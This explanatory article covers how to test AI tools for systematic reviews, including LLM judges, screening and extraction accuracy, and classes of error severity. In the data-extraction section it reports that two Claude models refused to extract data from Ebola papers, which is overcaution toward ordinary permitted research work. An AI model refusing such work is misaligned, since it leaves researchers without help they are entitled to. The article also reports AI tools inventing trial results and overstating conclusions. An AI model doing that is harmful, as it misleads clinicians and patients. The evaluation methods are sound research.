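Even if the tester removes names and formatting, experts may still recognise AI writing. Lozano and colleagues tested this with ten questions. For each question, raters saw one summary by a headache specialist and three by AI systems based on Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each rater assessed five questions, which gave 50 sets of ratings. Raters identified the specialist's text in 32 of the 50 (64%), compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

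If raters either recognised the text or guessed at random, they recognised it about 52% of the time, since 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.64. One giveaway was that some AI summaries described themselves as systematic reviews. Some raters also took typing and grammar mistakes as a sign of a human author.

Raters preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of the 50 sets. They often knew who had written it, so some of that preference may reflect loyalty to a colleague or distrust of AI. To investigate this, a tester can ask raters to guess who wrote each text after they have scored them all, then compare the preferences of those who guessed right with those who guessed wrong. A difference between the groups would not prove bias, because raters may also assume that the text they like best is by a human.

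The specialists' summaries and Sonnet's had nearly identical correctness scores, 9.14 and 9.12 out of 10. For usefulness, the specialists' summaries averaged 8.14 and Sonnet's 7.34. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057), but the study was too small to tell a negligible difference from an important one, because the p-value corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 1.6 points in the specialists' favour. Another limitation is that the AI summaries date from early 2025.

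### Accurate syntheses with little insight

Both storm experts scored all three Spanish-plume syntheses higher on veracity (factual accuracy) than on insight. Reviewer B gave 3.6 to 3.8 for veracity and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. Reviewer A's scores differed less, with Claude Code receiving 4.3 for veracity and 4.2 for insight.

The instructions may have caused some of this. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave each tool the same 102 papers and required a source and page for every claim. They later noted that their rules penalized unsupported statements but did not reward good interpretation. Unlike the headache study, theirs also included no human-written synthesis for comparison, so nobody knows what score B would have given one for insight.

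The experts caught mistakes that a less specialised reader would probably miss. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 papers contain the same mistake, so checking the synthesis against its sources might not have revealed it.

But even an expert could not always judge accuracy by reading alone. Reviewer A checked NotebookLM's two direct quotations against the papers and found both citations wrong. One quotation came from a referee's comment on a manuscript, and the other had the wrong page number. Reviewer A still gave that synthesis an average veracity score of 4.2 out of 5. Testers measuring a text's accuracy should therefore combine expert ratings with a check of individual claims and quotations.

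Reviewer A had also led the human review of the same 102 papers, so A was well qualified to find errors but may also have been more favourable to a synthesis that agreed with that review.

### Automated judges of whole texts

The headache specialists needed more than 120 hours to rate 200 summaries, or over half an hour per summary. A language model can do this in minutes, but its ratings may differ from those of experts.

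Zhao and colleagues gave 500 of their comparisons to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and ranked the nine AI systems and the human drafts by its choices. They compared this ranking with the experts' using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for overall usefulness was 0.467. The human drafts ranked first in the experts' ranking but eighth out of ten in the model's.

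The human drafts account for most of the disagreement. The correlation recalculated from the two published rankings is 0.64, which differs from the published figure, perhaps because that figure uses only the 500 sampled comparisons. Without the human drafts, the recalculated correlation is 0.97. This judge was quite good at ranking AI systems against each other but useless for deciding whether they had reached human quality.

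Checking the first model against a second would not have solved the problem. On overall usefulness, Qwen3-235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on about 75% of the comparisons but with the experts on only 61%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI judges share a bias toward polished prose.

Other models did better, with correlations of 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Showing the judge how experts had decided similar comparisons, along with research gaps taken from human drafts, raised these figures to 0.952 and 0.976, and Qwen3-235B's to 0.792. Some of this gain may come from teaching the judge what human drafts look like, which would help less on a test without human drafts.

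An automated judge can also come close to experts' average score but miss differences between systems. Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in materials science*, tested two models on 20 questions about making graphene. Each model answered with and without access to a collection of 300 papers, and blinded experts scored the answers from 0 to 10. The experts' average score was 6.41, and a GPT-4o judge's was 6.00. But the experts scored answers written with access to the papers higher, by 0.55 points for one model and 1.00 for the other. The judge scored the first model's answers higher without the papers and the second model's about the same either way.

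Cho and colleagues also used RAGAS, software that splits text into claims and, in this test, measured factual recall. Its average score of 3.76 was far too low, but it measured improvements of 0.52 and 1.03, almost the same as in the expert ratings. A developer choosing between two versions of a system would have done better with RAGAS. With only 20 questions, some of the agreement with the experts could be luck.

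Testers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Specialists wrote rubrics for 100 computer science questions in ScholarQABench, and a language model checked the answers against these rubrics. The questions later evolved into ScholarQA-CS2, part of the AstaBench test suite, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a post by Ai2, the research institute that helped build OpenScholar.

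For ten of the questions, Asai and colleagues had two people write rubrics separately and scored the same AI answers with each rubric. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79, or 0.60 without the general criteria that both rubrics shared, such as length. So even a judge that applied every rubric perfectly would give scores that depend on who wrote the rubric. The specialists had also seen answers from four AI services before finalising their rubrics, which may have led them to add points that AI systems typically include.

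### Automated judges of single claims

Checking one claim against a supplied text is easier to define than judging a whole review. Jung and colleagues tested their judge on 129 claims from AI syntheses that two doctors labelled as supported, contradicted or not supported, with a third doctor settling disagreements. They used another 119 claims to test how well the judge measured recall.

| Who is compared | Agreement on precision labels | Kappa for precision | Kappa for recall |
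|---|---|---|---|
| The two doctors | 69.1% | 0.519 | 0.658 |
| The judge and a doctor, on average | 69.5% | 0.512 | 0.695 |

The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa of 0.512 isn't directly comparable to the rank correlation of 0.467 that Zhao and colleagues found, because kappa compares labels one claim at a time, while a rank correlation compares the final order of a few systems. It is more informative to compare each judge with the human experts on the same task. By that standard, Qwen3-235B did worse than GPT-5.4-mini, since its 61% agreement was far below the 86% that experts reached with each other.

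Jung and colleagues tried three models with different prompts and settings, then reported the best combination's results on the same labelled claims they had used to choose it. Choosing the best of many results this way tends to overstate its performance, so the combination may do slightly worse on new claims. Testing it on a new set of labelled claims would measure the difference.

### What agreement with experts establishes

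An automated judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other can reasonably replace one of them for calculating average scores. It may still be wrong quite often, because the experts are too. Suppose two doctors choose among three labels, are equally accurate, make mistakes independently and pick either wrong label equally often. To agree on 69% of claims, each would have to be right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18²/2 is about 0.69. A judge as accurate as one of these doctors would then mislabel nearly one claim in five. If the doctors tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy could be even lower.

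Agreement is also a poor measure of how well a judge detects rare labels. Only 19 of the 129 claims contradicted the review, but contradictions are the errors that matter most in a test of medical syntheses. A judge that labelled all 19 "not supported" and got every other claim right would never detect a contradiction, yet it would match the final labels on 85% of claims with a kappa of 0.74, well above the doctors' 0.519.

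The judge that Jung and colleagues used performed reasonably well, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.837 against the final labels. Its F1 for contradicted claims must have been at least 3 × 0.837 − 2, or 0.51, even if it scored perfectly on the other two labels. It could have been much higher, but 19 contradicted claims are too few to measure it well. For example, if a judge detected 17 of the 19, its true detection rate could be from roughly 69% to 97%.

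### Validating a judge on rare errors

To measure the detection rate more precisely, a tester needs more examples of the rare error. If 5% of claims are contradicted, finding 100 of them by random sampling means labelling about 2,000 claims, which would take one doctor 200 hours at six minutes per claim. The tester can save time by having the judge sort the claims first.

1. Run the judge on all the claims, with its model version, prompt and settings fixed.
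2. Draw one random sample from the claims it flagged as contradicted and another from those it did not flag.
3. Mix the two samples and have specialists label every claim without seeing the judge's verdict, settling disagreements as in adjudication.
4. Scale each sample's results up to the group it came from.

For example, suppose a judge flags 500 of 8,000 claims. The specialists label 100 of the flagged claims and confirm 70 as contradictions. They also label 300 of the other 7,500 claims and find 3 contradictions that the judge missed. In the labelled sample, the judge detected 70 of 73 contradictions, or 96%. But scaling these rates up to all 8,000 claims gives about 350 contradictions among the flagged claims and 75 among the rest, so the judge detected about 350 of 425, or 82%.

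Most of the uncertainty comes from the three missed contradictions. A count of 3 in 300 is compatible with a rate between about 0.2% and 2.9%, which would put the judge's detection rate anywhere from 62% to 96%. Extra labels are therefore most useful for claims the judge did not flag. Testers can label a larger share of the suspicious ones, such as those a second judge flagged, as long as they scale up that group's results separately.

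Testers can also plant errors in correct claims by reversing an effect, removing a warning or changing "may" to "does". Because they know the right label in advance, they can easily produce hundreds of examples and measure detection separately for each type of error. A judge that misses many planted errors is unsuitable. However, planted errors are often more obvious than natural ones, so a judge that catches nearly all of them still has to pass the test on real claims.

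The judge's false alarms also need measuring on a set with a realistic share of contradictions. If the judge detects 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 3% of other claims, about 84% of its flags would be right in a set like the 129 labelled claims, where 15% are contradictions. If only 5% of claims were contradictions, about 61% of the same judge's flags would be right.

An automated judge's validation results apply only to the kind of text it was tested on. A judge tested on short, cautious syntheses may do worse on long ones full of numbers, and it may behave differently when its model is updated. Testers who keep a few hundred expert-labelled claims private can repeat the check after each change.

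## Testing each stage of a systematic review

Experts and automated judges rate the finished text, so a low score doesn't show which stage of the review went wrong. Many testers therefore also score each stage separately. This also makes it easier to compare AI systems with people, because both can screen the same abstracts or fill in the same table.

| Stage | What the tester compares with the experts' work | Usual measure |
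|---|---|---|
| Search | Studies found | Recall |
| Screening | Decisions to keep or reject records | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Data extraction | Values in the table | Accuracy, or precision and recall |
| Appraisal of bias | Ratings of each study | Agreement beyond chance |
| Pooling | Combined effect and its confidence interval | Difference from the experts' estimate |

Testers can run a stage in isolation, giving the system the experts' output from the previous stage, or in sequence, so that the system's earlier mistakes carry over. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) introduces AgentSLR, a test based on reviews of dangerous infectious diseases, which tests screening both ways. In one run, the model screens abstracts and then reads the full text of the papers it kept. In another, it reads the full text of the papers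 that human screeners kept. If it misses many more studies in the first run, abstract screening is losing them. Of five models, DeepSeek-V3.2 came last in screening but was competitive in data extraction, a difference that one overall score would not show.

Otto-SR has undergone one of the most extensive sets of stage tests. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, its developers describe four phases of testing, covering screening, data extraction, appraisal of bias, and the reproduction and updating of twelve Cochrane reviews. For comparison, graduate-level researchers also did the screening and data extraction.

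### Search

Calculating a search's recall requires a topic on which somebody has already found the relevant papers. The published review of the Spanish plume lists 102 articles that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find these articles without using the review. The web version of Claude found 7, Claude Code 15, Gemini Deep Research 16, ChatGPT Deep Research 40 and Codex 42. Together, the five tools found 57 of the 102 articles.

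Restricted access explains much of the shortfall. The researchers ran Codex and Claude Code twice with the same prompt, once without a university library login and once with one. With the login, Codex's count rose from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. One publisher's website also blocked Claude Code's automated requests, even for free articles, but did not block Codex's. Another publisher offers its older articles only as scanned images, so a text search cannot find the phrase in them.

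Access probably matters more here than in a typical medical review. A drug trial normally names the drug in its abstract, but most of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing, so a search of titles and abstracts would miss them. But the five tools did poorly even on the 18 articles that discuss the plume in some depth. Without a controlled login, each found between 4 and 12 of them. A tester should therefore record what the system could access and require a full list of the articles it found. Gemini reported 35 suitable articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

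A fixed collection of papers removes these differences in access. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su et al., 2026) combines a collection of 140,585 PubMed articles with questions from 422 meta-analyses in Nature Portfolio journals. The AI system ranks the articles, and the tester counts how many of the studies the experts included are near the top. If the experts included 20 studies and 15 of them are among the first 100 articles, recall at that depth is 75% and precision is 15%.

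The collection includes articles that turned up when the researchers searched PubMed for the experts' studies, so it contains many near misses. This makes it a harder test than the one by Ha and colleagues, in which most of the irrelevant abstracts were chosen at random. The collection's main weakness is that the researchers could match only about half of the experts' studies to PubMed. In the 86 meta-analyses they used for testing, they matched an average of 68%. A system could therefore score 100% for recall after finding only about two thirds of the studies in the original reviews. The unmatched studies may also be harder to find, for example because they appeared outside the journals PubMed covers.

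Xie and colleagues found that high recall in the search did not guarantee good screening. A longer list of candidates contains more eligible studies but also more papers the system has to reject. Screening may also be difficult because the inclusion criteria written by AI systems could differ considerably from the experts'.

They measure this difference with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and score two criteria as similar if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. This measure is crude for criteria that depend on a single word. "Trials lasting at least 12 weeks" and "trials lasting at most 12 weeks" would probably score as very similar but select almost entirely different studies.

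### Screening

In the first phase of the otto-SR study, otto-SR and human researchers screened 32,357 citations from five reviews. Otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that the original reviewers had included, and the human researchers kept 81.7%. Specificity was nearly the same, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the humans. Otto-SR therefore missed far fewer studies without creating much extra reading.

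The human score is surprisingly low. Otto-SR's human comparators missed 18% of the relevant studies, compared with 3% for pairs of volunteers in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues. In a conference abstract from May 2026, also titled *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao describes the otto-SR comparison as one with "traditional dual human workflows", which normally means two people checking each record. The tasks differed, however, because the volunteers read only abstracts, and a team that also screens full texts can miss studies at that stage too. Still, the result is better evidence that otto-SR outperforms these particular researchers than that it outperforms an experienced Cochrane team.

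The reference for this phase was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts, so any eligible study that otto-SR kept but the reviewers had overlooked counted as a false alarm.

High specificity is also easier to reach when most records are obviously irrelevant, as they usually are at the start of screening. By the time reviewers read full texts, they have already excluded the easy cases. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a preprint on a two-year research programme, reports a sensitivity of at least 99% for full-text screening but a specificity of only 6–22%. The researchers had set up their system to keep doubtful papers.

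With such low specificity, its accuracy could reach 75–93% only if at least two thirds of the papers were eligible. A system that kept every paper without reading it would have been at most about seven percentage points less accurate.

The Spanish-plume study found the same pattern in a similar task. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools to record how each of the 102 articles used the term. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discussed the plume substantially. But of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing, Claude Code misclassified 40% as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. In screening for substantial articles, the tools would therefore have had a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 60%, 23% and 21% respectively. Someone relying on Codex would have had 84 articles to read closely instead of 18. A synthesis built on these classifications could also greatly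 exaggerate how thoroughly researchers have studied the plume.

Small reviews make recall hard to measure. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* covers five reviews with between 20 and 70 eligible studies each. In title and abstract screening, Llama 3.1 had a recall of 90–100% and reduced the human workload by 62–97%. Qwen 2.5 reduced it by 76–99% but had a recall of only 77–89%. In the smallest review, one missed study lowers recall by five percentage points, and even finding all 20 studies is compatible with a true recall as low as 83%.

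### Data extraction

The second phase of the otto-SR study covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. Otto-SR got 93.1% right and the human researchers got 79.7%. Across all the data points, these rates would mean about 310 errors for otto-SR and 910 for the humans. The studies averaged about nine data points each, so if otto-SR's errors were independent, about 53% of the studies (0.931⁹) would have no errors. The real share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in studies that are hard to read.

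For this phase, blinded adjudicators created the reference by correcting the original reviews' data. If they rechecked only the points where otto-SR disagreed with the original reviewers, otto-SR's score is probably slightly too high. The comparison with human researchers is also fair only if the adjudicators rechecked those researchers' disagreements with the original reviews in the same way.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish wrong values from missing ones. It also doesn't work well when a paper reports several results of the same kind, because the tester must first decide which AI entry corresponds to which expert entry. AgentSLR uses three questions to address these problems.

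- Flagging: did the model notice that the paper contains this kind of data?
- Count: did it produce the right number of records?
- Field-level extraction: do the records contain the right values?

Suppose the experts recorded two outbreaks from a paper and the model recorded five. The count score treats two of the five as correct and three as surplus, regardless of their content. Precision is 2/5, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 0.57. To score the fields, software then pairs the model's records with the experts' so that their total similarity is as high as possible. This slightly favors the model, since a wrong record may be paired with whichever expert record it happens to resemble.

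The AgentSLR researchers used expert data on Ebola, Lassa, SARS and Zika. The table shows the range of F1 scores for the five models.

| Kind of data | Flagging | Count | Field-level extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiological parameters, such as fatality rates | 0.60–0.72 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Mathematical models of how the disease spreads | 0.87–0.93 | 0.68–0.93 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Outbreaks (Lassa and Zika only) | 0.61–0.68 | 0.69–0.87 | 0.75–0.84 |

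The AI models usually detected when a paper contained a mathematical model of disease spread, but often got its details wrong. No AI model's field-level score averaged more than 0.67 across the three kinds of data, though two teams of epidemiologists would not score a perfect 1 against each other either. The comparison excludes Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task. Refusing would be a serious failure in practice, because a model that won't process papers on Ebola can't be used for a review of Ebola research.

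### Missing and mismatched data

Several studies suggest that AI systems omit results more often than they copy them wrongly. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, tested Gemini-2.0-flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on 58 trials from six meta-analyses. They extracted the reference data directly from the trial reports, which avoided carrying over errors from the published meta-analyses. All three models had high precision but poor recall.

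Prompts written for each medical topic worked best and raised recall by up to 15%. They named the outcomes the meta-analysis needed, which human reviewers would find in their protocol. A test with a generic prompt may therefore underestimate how well a model would do in a real review.

*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* also reports that, in the two-year programme, the accuracy of the values the system extracted was 98–100%, while completeness was 85–98%. Completeness was lower for studies with many subgroups and for studies with non-significant findings. Missing data from studies with non-significant findings could bias a meta-analysis. Suppose that, of ten equally large trials, five find that a treatment adds 10 minutes of sleep and five find no effect. The average effect is 5 minutes, but if the system omits two of the trials that found no effect, the average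 rises to 6.25 minutes, even though every extracted value is correct.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested how well three models from 2024 extracted data from studies used in Japanese sepsis guidelines. On average, 82–92% of entries for background information, such as study design, were free of errors. For outcomes such as deaths, the figure was 28–81%, and most errors were missing values.

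Some of that gap comes from the scoring rules. A background entry could count as error-free if about 80% of its information was correct, while an outcome entry needed every number to be right. But the models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the extraction in three sessions over several weeks, only 45–66% of the outcome entries agreed across sessions. The models are now old, but the result is a good reason to run any extraction test more than once.

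Accuracy also depends on the kind of information being extracted. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on extracting 22 fields from 91 papers about AI for brain scans. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' entry exactly, after some standardisation of abbreviations and numbers.

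| Complexity | Examples | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Year, study design | 88.9–92.9% |
| Medium | Journal, type of scan | 47.0–63.3% |
| High | Sample size, method of validation | 2.7–15.5% |

Formatting explains part of this steep fall. One field asked for the main measure of how well each paper's AI tool performed, and all four models scored 0% on it. They had often found the right result but written it differently, for example as a decimal instead of a percentage. When the researchers accepted answers with the same meaning, the models scored 89.0–97.8% on this field. Correcting the scores for this field would raise the high-complexity group's range to roughly 15–30%.

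Format probably affected other fields too. The models matched the experts' entry for the journal in only about a third of papers, although identifying a journal's name requires no judgement. They scored 1–3% on the type of validation, for which the instructions give two options, internal and external. Random guessing should do much better, so the models and the experts were probably using different labels or definitions. Complex fields may well be harder to extract, but we can't tell how much harder from these figures. Specialists could measure the difference by rescoring a sample of the mismatches, counting entries as matches if they mean the same thing.

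Around 90% or more of the errors in this study were wrong values rather than omissions, unlike in the three studies on missing data. The difference may be due to the fields being extracted, because nearly every paper has a study design and a type of scan to report, while outcome data can be scattered across tables or absent. A tester should report omissions and wrong values separately, because a reviewer can easily see an empty cell but has to open the paper to find a wrong number.

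Asking the system for a supporting quotation makes those numbers easier to check. Al Kalbani and colleagues required a quotation and page number for each of the 102 articles and used a script to look them up. Codex and Claude Code quoted every passage word for word, while NotebookLM changed the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. But the tools misclassified many passing mentions in these same databases, so a system can quote a paper correctly and still misjudge the importance of the passage.

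### Appraisal of bias

The third phase of the otto-SR study compared otto-SR's risk-of-bias ratings of 345 studies from 12 reviews, again with a reference that blinded adjudicators had corrected. Agreement was 0.98 for RoB 2, the tool for randomized trials; 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, for observational studies; and 0.74 for QUADAS-2, for diagnostic test studies. The human researchers did not take part in this phase, so it doesn't show whether otto-SR rates bias better than people do.

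The measure was Gwet's AC2, an extension of AC1 that can give partial credit for near misses, such as "some concerns" instead of "high risk". Like AC1, it can be high when most studies fall into one category, even if the system misses the exceptions, which could be the badly flawed trials that the appraisal is meant to find. Testers should therefore also report what share of the experts' high-risk studies the system rated high risk.

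Results can vary widely between models. One field in the neuroimaging test was the risk of data leakage, meaning that information from a paper's test data may have been available when its AI tool was trained. For this field, Sulaimanov and colleagues found that GPT 5.2 matched the experts on 26.4% of papers and Gemini 3 Pro on 81.3%.

An AI system's overall rating can also match the experts' rating for the wrong reason. Experts might rate a trial as having a high risk of bias because the doctors could predict which treatment the next patient would get, while the AI system gives the same rating because many patients dropped out. Comparing the ratings for each domain of bias would reveal the difference.

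### Pooling and the final conclusion

Standard statistical software can do the arithmetic of a meta-analysis, so an AI system that uses it with the experts' data and method should get the same answer they did. The difficult part is choosing which trials to combine, which follow-up time to use and whether the trials are similar enough to average. A tester can check the arithmetic by giving the system a finished data table, and check the choices by giving it only the trial reports and the protocol.

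Researchers have tested evidence synthesis much less than the other stages. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* covers 123 articles found by a search in November 2022. Of these, 89 applied automation to record screening, 13 to data extraction and 2 to evidence synthesis.

The last phase of the otto-SR study comes closest to testing the whole process. Starting from 146,276 citations, otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analysis of twelve Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. In the new meta-analyses, the effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

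Some of the 50 additional studies may have appeared after the original authors finished searching, so they would not count as missed. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the project's web page, reports a median of two studies per review that the original authors probably missed. The average was about four additional studies per review, so a few reviews must account for much of the total.

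A change in significance also doesn't necessarily mean the original conclusion was wrong. An estimated effect 1.6 standard errors from zero is not significant by the usual threshold. If a review gained 78% more data of the same quality and the estimate stayed the same, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √1.78, or 1.33. The effect would then be 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is significant.

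Before these meta-analyses were run, two people checked otto-SR's study selection and extracted data, so the three changed results don't show what otto-SR can do alone. The project's web page claims that language models can update reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance", but neither claim appears in the study's current abstract.

The study is still a preprint, more than a year after its first version appeared in June 2025. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the tool has not been released to the public, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the tests. Cochrane plans to compare human-only, semi-automated and fully automated methods on individual tasks within its own ongoing reviews, according to slides published by the National Academies. This could provide a more demanding human comparison than the graduate-level researchers did.

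The written conclusion needs its own test, because a correct pooled estimate can still lead to a misleading sentence. MetaSyn labels each conclusion as positive, negative or mixed. "Mixed" covers both evidence of no effect and conflicting evidence, so the labels can't show when a system confuses the two, which is a common mistake in MedEvidence.

### How errors combine

To use a study correctly, a system has to find it, keep it, copy its results and judge its risk of bias. If it succeeds 95% of the time at each of these four stages and its failures are independent, it handles about 81% of eligible studies (0.95⁴) without error.

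The weakest stage limits how much of the eligible literature a review captures. Without a library login, Codex found 41% of the Spanish-plume articles. If a system combined that search with otto-SR's screening and extraction rates, about 37% of eligible items would make it through all three stages (0.41 × 0.967 × 0.931). Perfect screening and extraction would raise this only to 41%, but a library login would raise it to about 72%. These rates come from different systems and fields, so they show only how much one weak stage can matter.

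Failures at different stages are rarely independent. A badly written paper may have a vague abstract, report its results only in a graph and leave out how patients were assigned to treatments, causing errors at every stage. When failures overlap like this, more studies come through intact than if the failures were independent. If each of four stages handles 95% of the studies correctly, the share that comes through all four can range from 80%, if different papers fail at each stage, to 95%, if the same papers fail every time. However, the papers that fail repeatedly may be older, smaller or less clearly reported, so losing them can bias the conclusion.

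If a model misinterprets what a data field means, it may also make the same mistake on every paper, and averaging the studies won't cancel it out. In the neuroimaging test, accuracy varied much more between data fields than between articles.

Mistakes at one stage can cause others later. In a review of adults, a system may wrongly keep a trial in children and then extract its results accurately. Testing extraction alone would miss this error because the test uses only trials that experts selected. Later stages can also correct earlier mistakes, for example when the system rejects that trial after reading the full text.

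The share of studies that the system keeps doesn't determine whether its conclusion is right, because some studies affect the result far more than others. Suppose ten small trials each find 20 extra minutes of sleep and have a weight of 1, while one large trial finds no effect and has a weight of 40. The pooled estimate is 200/50, or 4 minutes. If the system misses a small trial, the estimate is 180/49, or 3.7 minutes. If it misses the large one, the estimate is 20 minutes. Recall is 10/11, or 91%, in both cases. The system keeps 98% of the statistical weight in the first case but 20% in the second, so reporting that share would show the difference.

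A tester can find out which stage causes the most disagreement with the experts by replacing the system's work with theirs one stage at a time. Suppose a system's conclusions match the experts' in 60 of 100 reviews. If giving it the experts' list of studies raises this to 80, but correcting only the data it extracted from its own selection raises it to 63, finding and choosing studies is the bigger problem. If 15 reviews still don't match when the system has the experts' studies, data and bias ratings, the remaining problem is probably how it draws conclusions.

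## Which errors count as critical and what rate is acceptable

An overall error rate alone doesn't show whether anyone should use a system, so a tester has to sort errors by severity and decide how many of each kind to accept. If a test finds that 4% of a system's claims are wrong, the errors could be wrong page numbers, which mostly waste readers' time, or reversed treatment effects, which could harm patients.

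### Three classes of error

Factories face a similar problem when they inspect batches of goods, and many sort defects into critical, major and minor. On an electric kettle, an exposed live wire is critical because it could kill someone, a broken heating element is major, and a scratch is minor. Buyers often accept a batch with a few percent of minor defects but reject it if inspectors find a single critical one.

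The same classes work for AI syntheses. An error is critical if it could change a decision based on the synthesis. It is major if it gives readers a wrong idea of the evidence without changing the decision, and minor if it does neither. The table applies these rules for a doctor deciding what to recommend to a middle-aged patient.

| Error | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | The experts found that a drug prevents strokes, but the synthesis says that it causes them. | Critical |
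| Invented result | The synthesis cites a trial that doesn't exist as proof that the herbal tablet adds 40 minutes of sleep. | Critical |
| Omitted harm | The synthesis doesn't mention that the tablet interacts with a common blood thinner. | Critical |
| Overstated certainty | The experts wrote that the tablet may add a few minutes of sleep, but the synthesis says that it does. | Major |
| Wrong population | The synthesis describes a trial in older adults as a trial in adults of all ages. | Major |
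| Wrong page number | The reference gives page 8 for a quotation on page 6. | Minor |

*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (Gartlehner) gives similar definitions for CESAR, Cochrane's comparison of AI tools with human reviewers. Its most serious class, "major", covers errors that could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected, so it roughly matches "critical" in the table. The other two classes are moderate errors and inconsequential differences. Anyone comparing published rates of major errors should first check which definition the researchers used.

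Overall accuracy scores don't show how serious each error is. Training slides from Cochrane describe a test in which Claude extracted 16 items from each of ten trial reports. Apart from missing some data, Claude made two errors, inventing the data for a whole treatment group and rounding a standard deviation incorrectly.

A target for overall accuracy has the same weakness. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* concludes that the model met a goal set in advance, with 92.4% of its answers correct or satisfactory. But 5.2% were completely false, and a separate limit for false data might have changed that conclusion. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, report precision and recall of about 90% for two AI tools, but they also found seven invented results, or 4% of the extracted data.

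### How the decision determines the class

The same kind of error can belong to different classes. Suppose a synthesis says that the tablet shortens sleep by 3 minutes instead of lengthening it by 3. The direction is reversed, but the error is major rather than critical because both effects are too small for patients to notice, and a doctor would give the same advice either way. Overstated certainty would be critical for a health ministry that pays for treatments only when the evidence is strong.

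Errors that look trivial can also be critical. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* mentions cases in which the model gave the number of people who started a study as the number still in it at follow-up. If 200 people started and 120 remained, of whom 60 had recovered, this mistake would lower the recovery rate from 50% to 30%. By contrast, most of the faults reported in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* were missing details, such as the range of a measurement, that would not have changed how anyone interpreted the results.

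When the class isn't obvious, the tester can find out whether the error changes a decision.

1. Before the test, write down who will use the synthesis, what they will decide and what would change their mind.
2. Prepare two versions of the passage, one as the AI system wrote it and one with the error corrected.
3. Ask specialists what they would decide after reading each version, without telling them which one is correct.
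4. Class the error as critical if their decisions differ. If the decisions are the same but the specialists describe the size, certainty or scope of the effect differently, class it as major. Otherwise, class it as minor.

Several major errors can together change a decision that none of them would change alone. A synthesis might slightly exaggerate a benefit, play down a side effect and overstate the certainty of both. The specialists should therefore also compare the whole synthesis with a corrected version.

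Critical errors are harder to define for a general-purpose assistant because the tester doesn't know what decisions its users will make. A student, a patient and a surgeon may all ask the same question. The cautious choice is to classify errors by the most serious decision users commonly make with the product, and to state that decision in the results.

### Why the rule must come first

Whether an error "could change a decision" is partly a matter of judgement, so testers have room to reach the result they want. Suppose a test of 1,000 claims finds six clearly critical errors and ten borderline ones. The critical error rate is 0.6% if none of the borderline errors count and 1.6% if all do. If the limit is 1%, testers who already know these numbers can pass or fail the system through how they classify the borderline errors.

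In *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (2026), Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, therefore advises reviewers to set their limits in advance. CESAR's own limits have changed. The limit for major errors in data extraction was 2.5% in Gartlehner's slides from April 2026 and 2% in Flemyng's article from June. Such a change does no harm if it comes before the first results, but outsiders need a dated record to check that it did. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published CESAR's protocol in August, in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (2026).

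### Summaries that go beyond the study

Some errors are hard to classify because the AI system changes only a word or two. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models broaden a study's conclusions. They had ten models summarize 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*, and had some of the models summarize 100 full medical articles, for a total of 4,900 summaries.

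A conclusion counted as "generalized" if it made a claim about a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Two researchers coded the texts using criteria they had registered in advance. A third, who didn't know who had written each summary, coded 100 of the texts and largely agreed with the first two (kappa 0.79 to 0.95).

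Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a generalized conclusion. The table shows the corresponding percentages for summaries of those abstracts, produced with a simple request and with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
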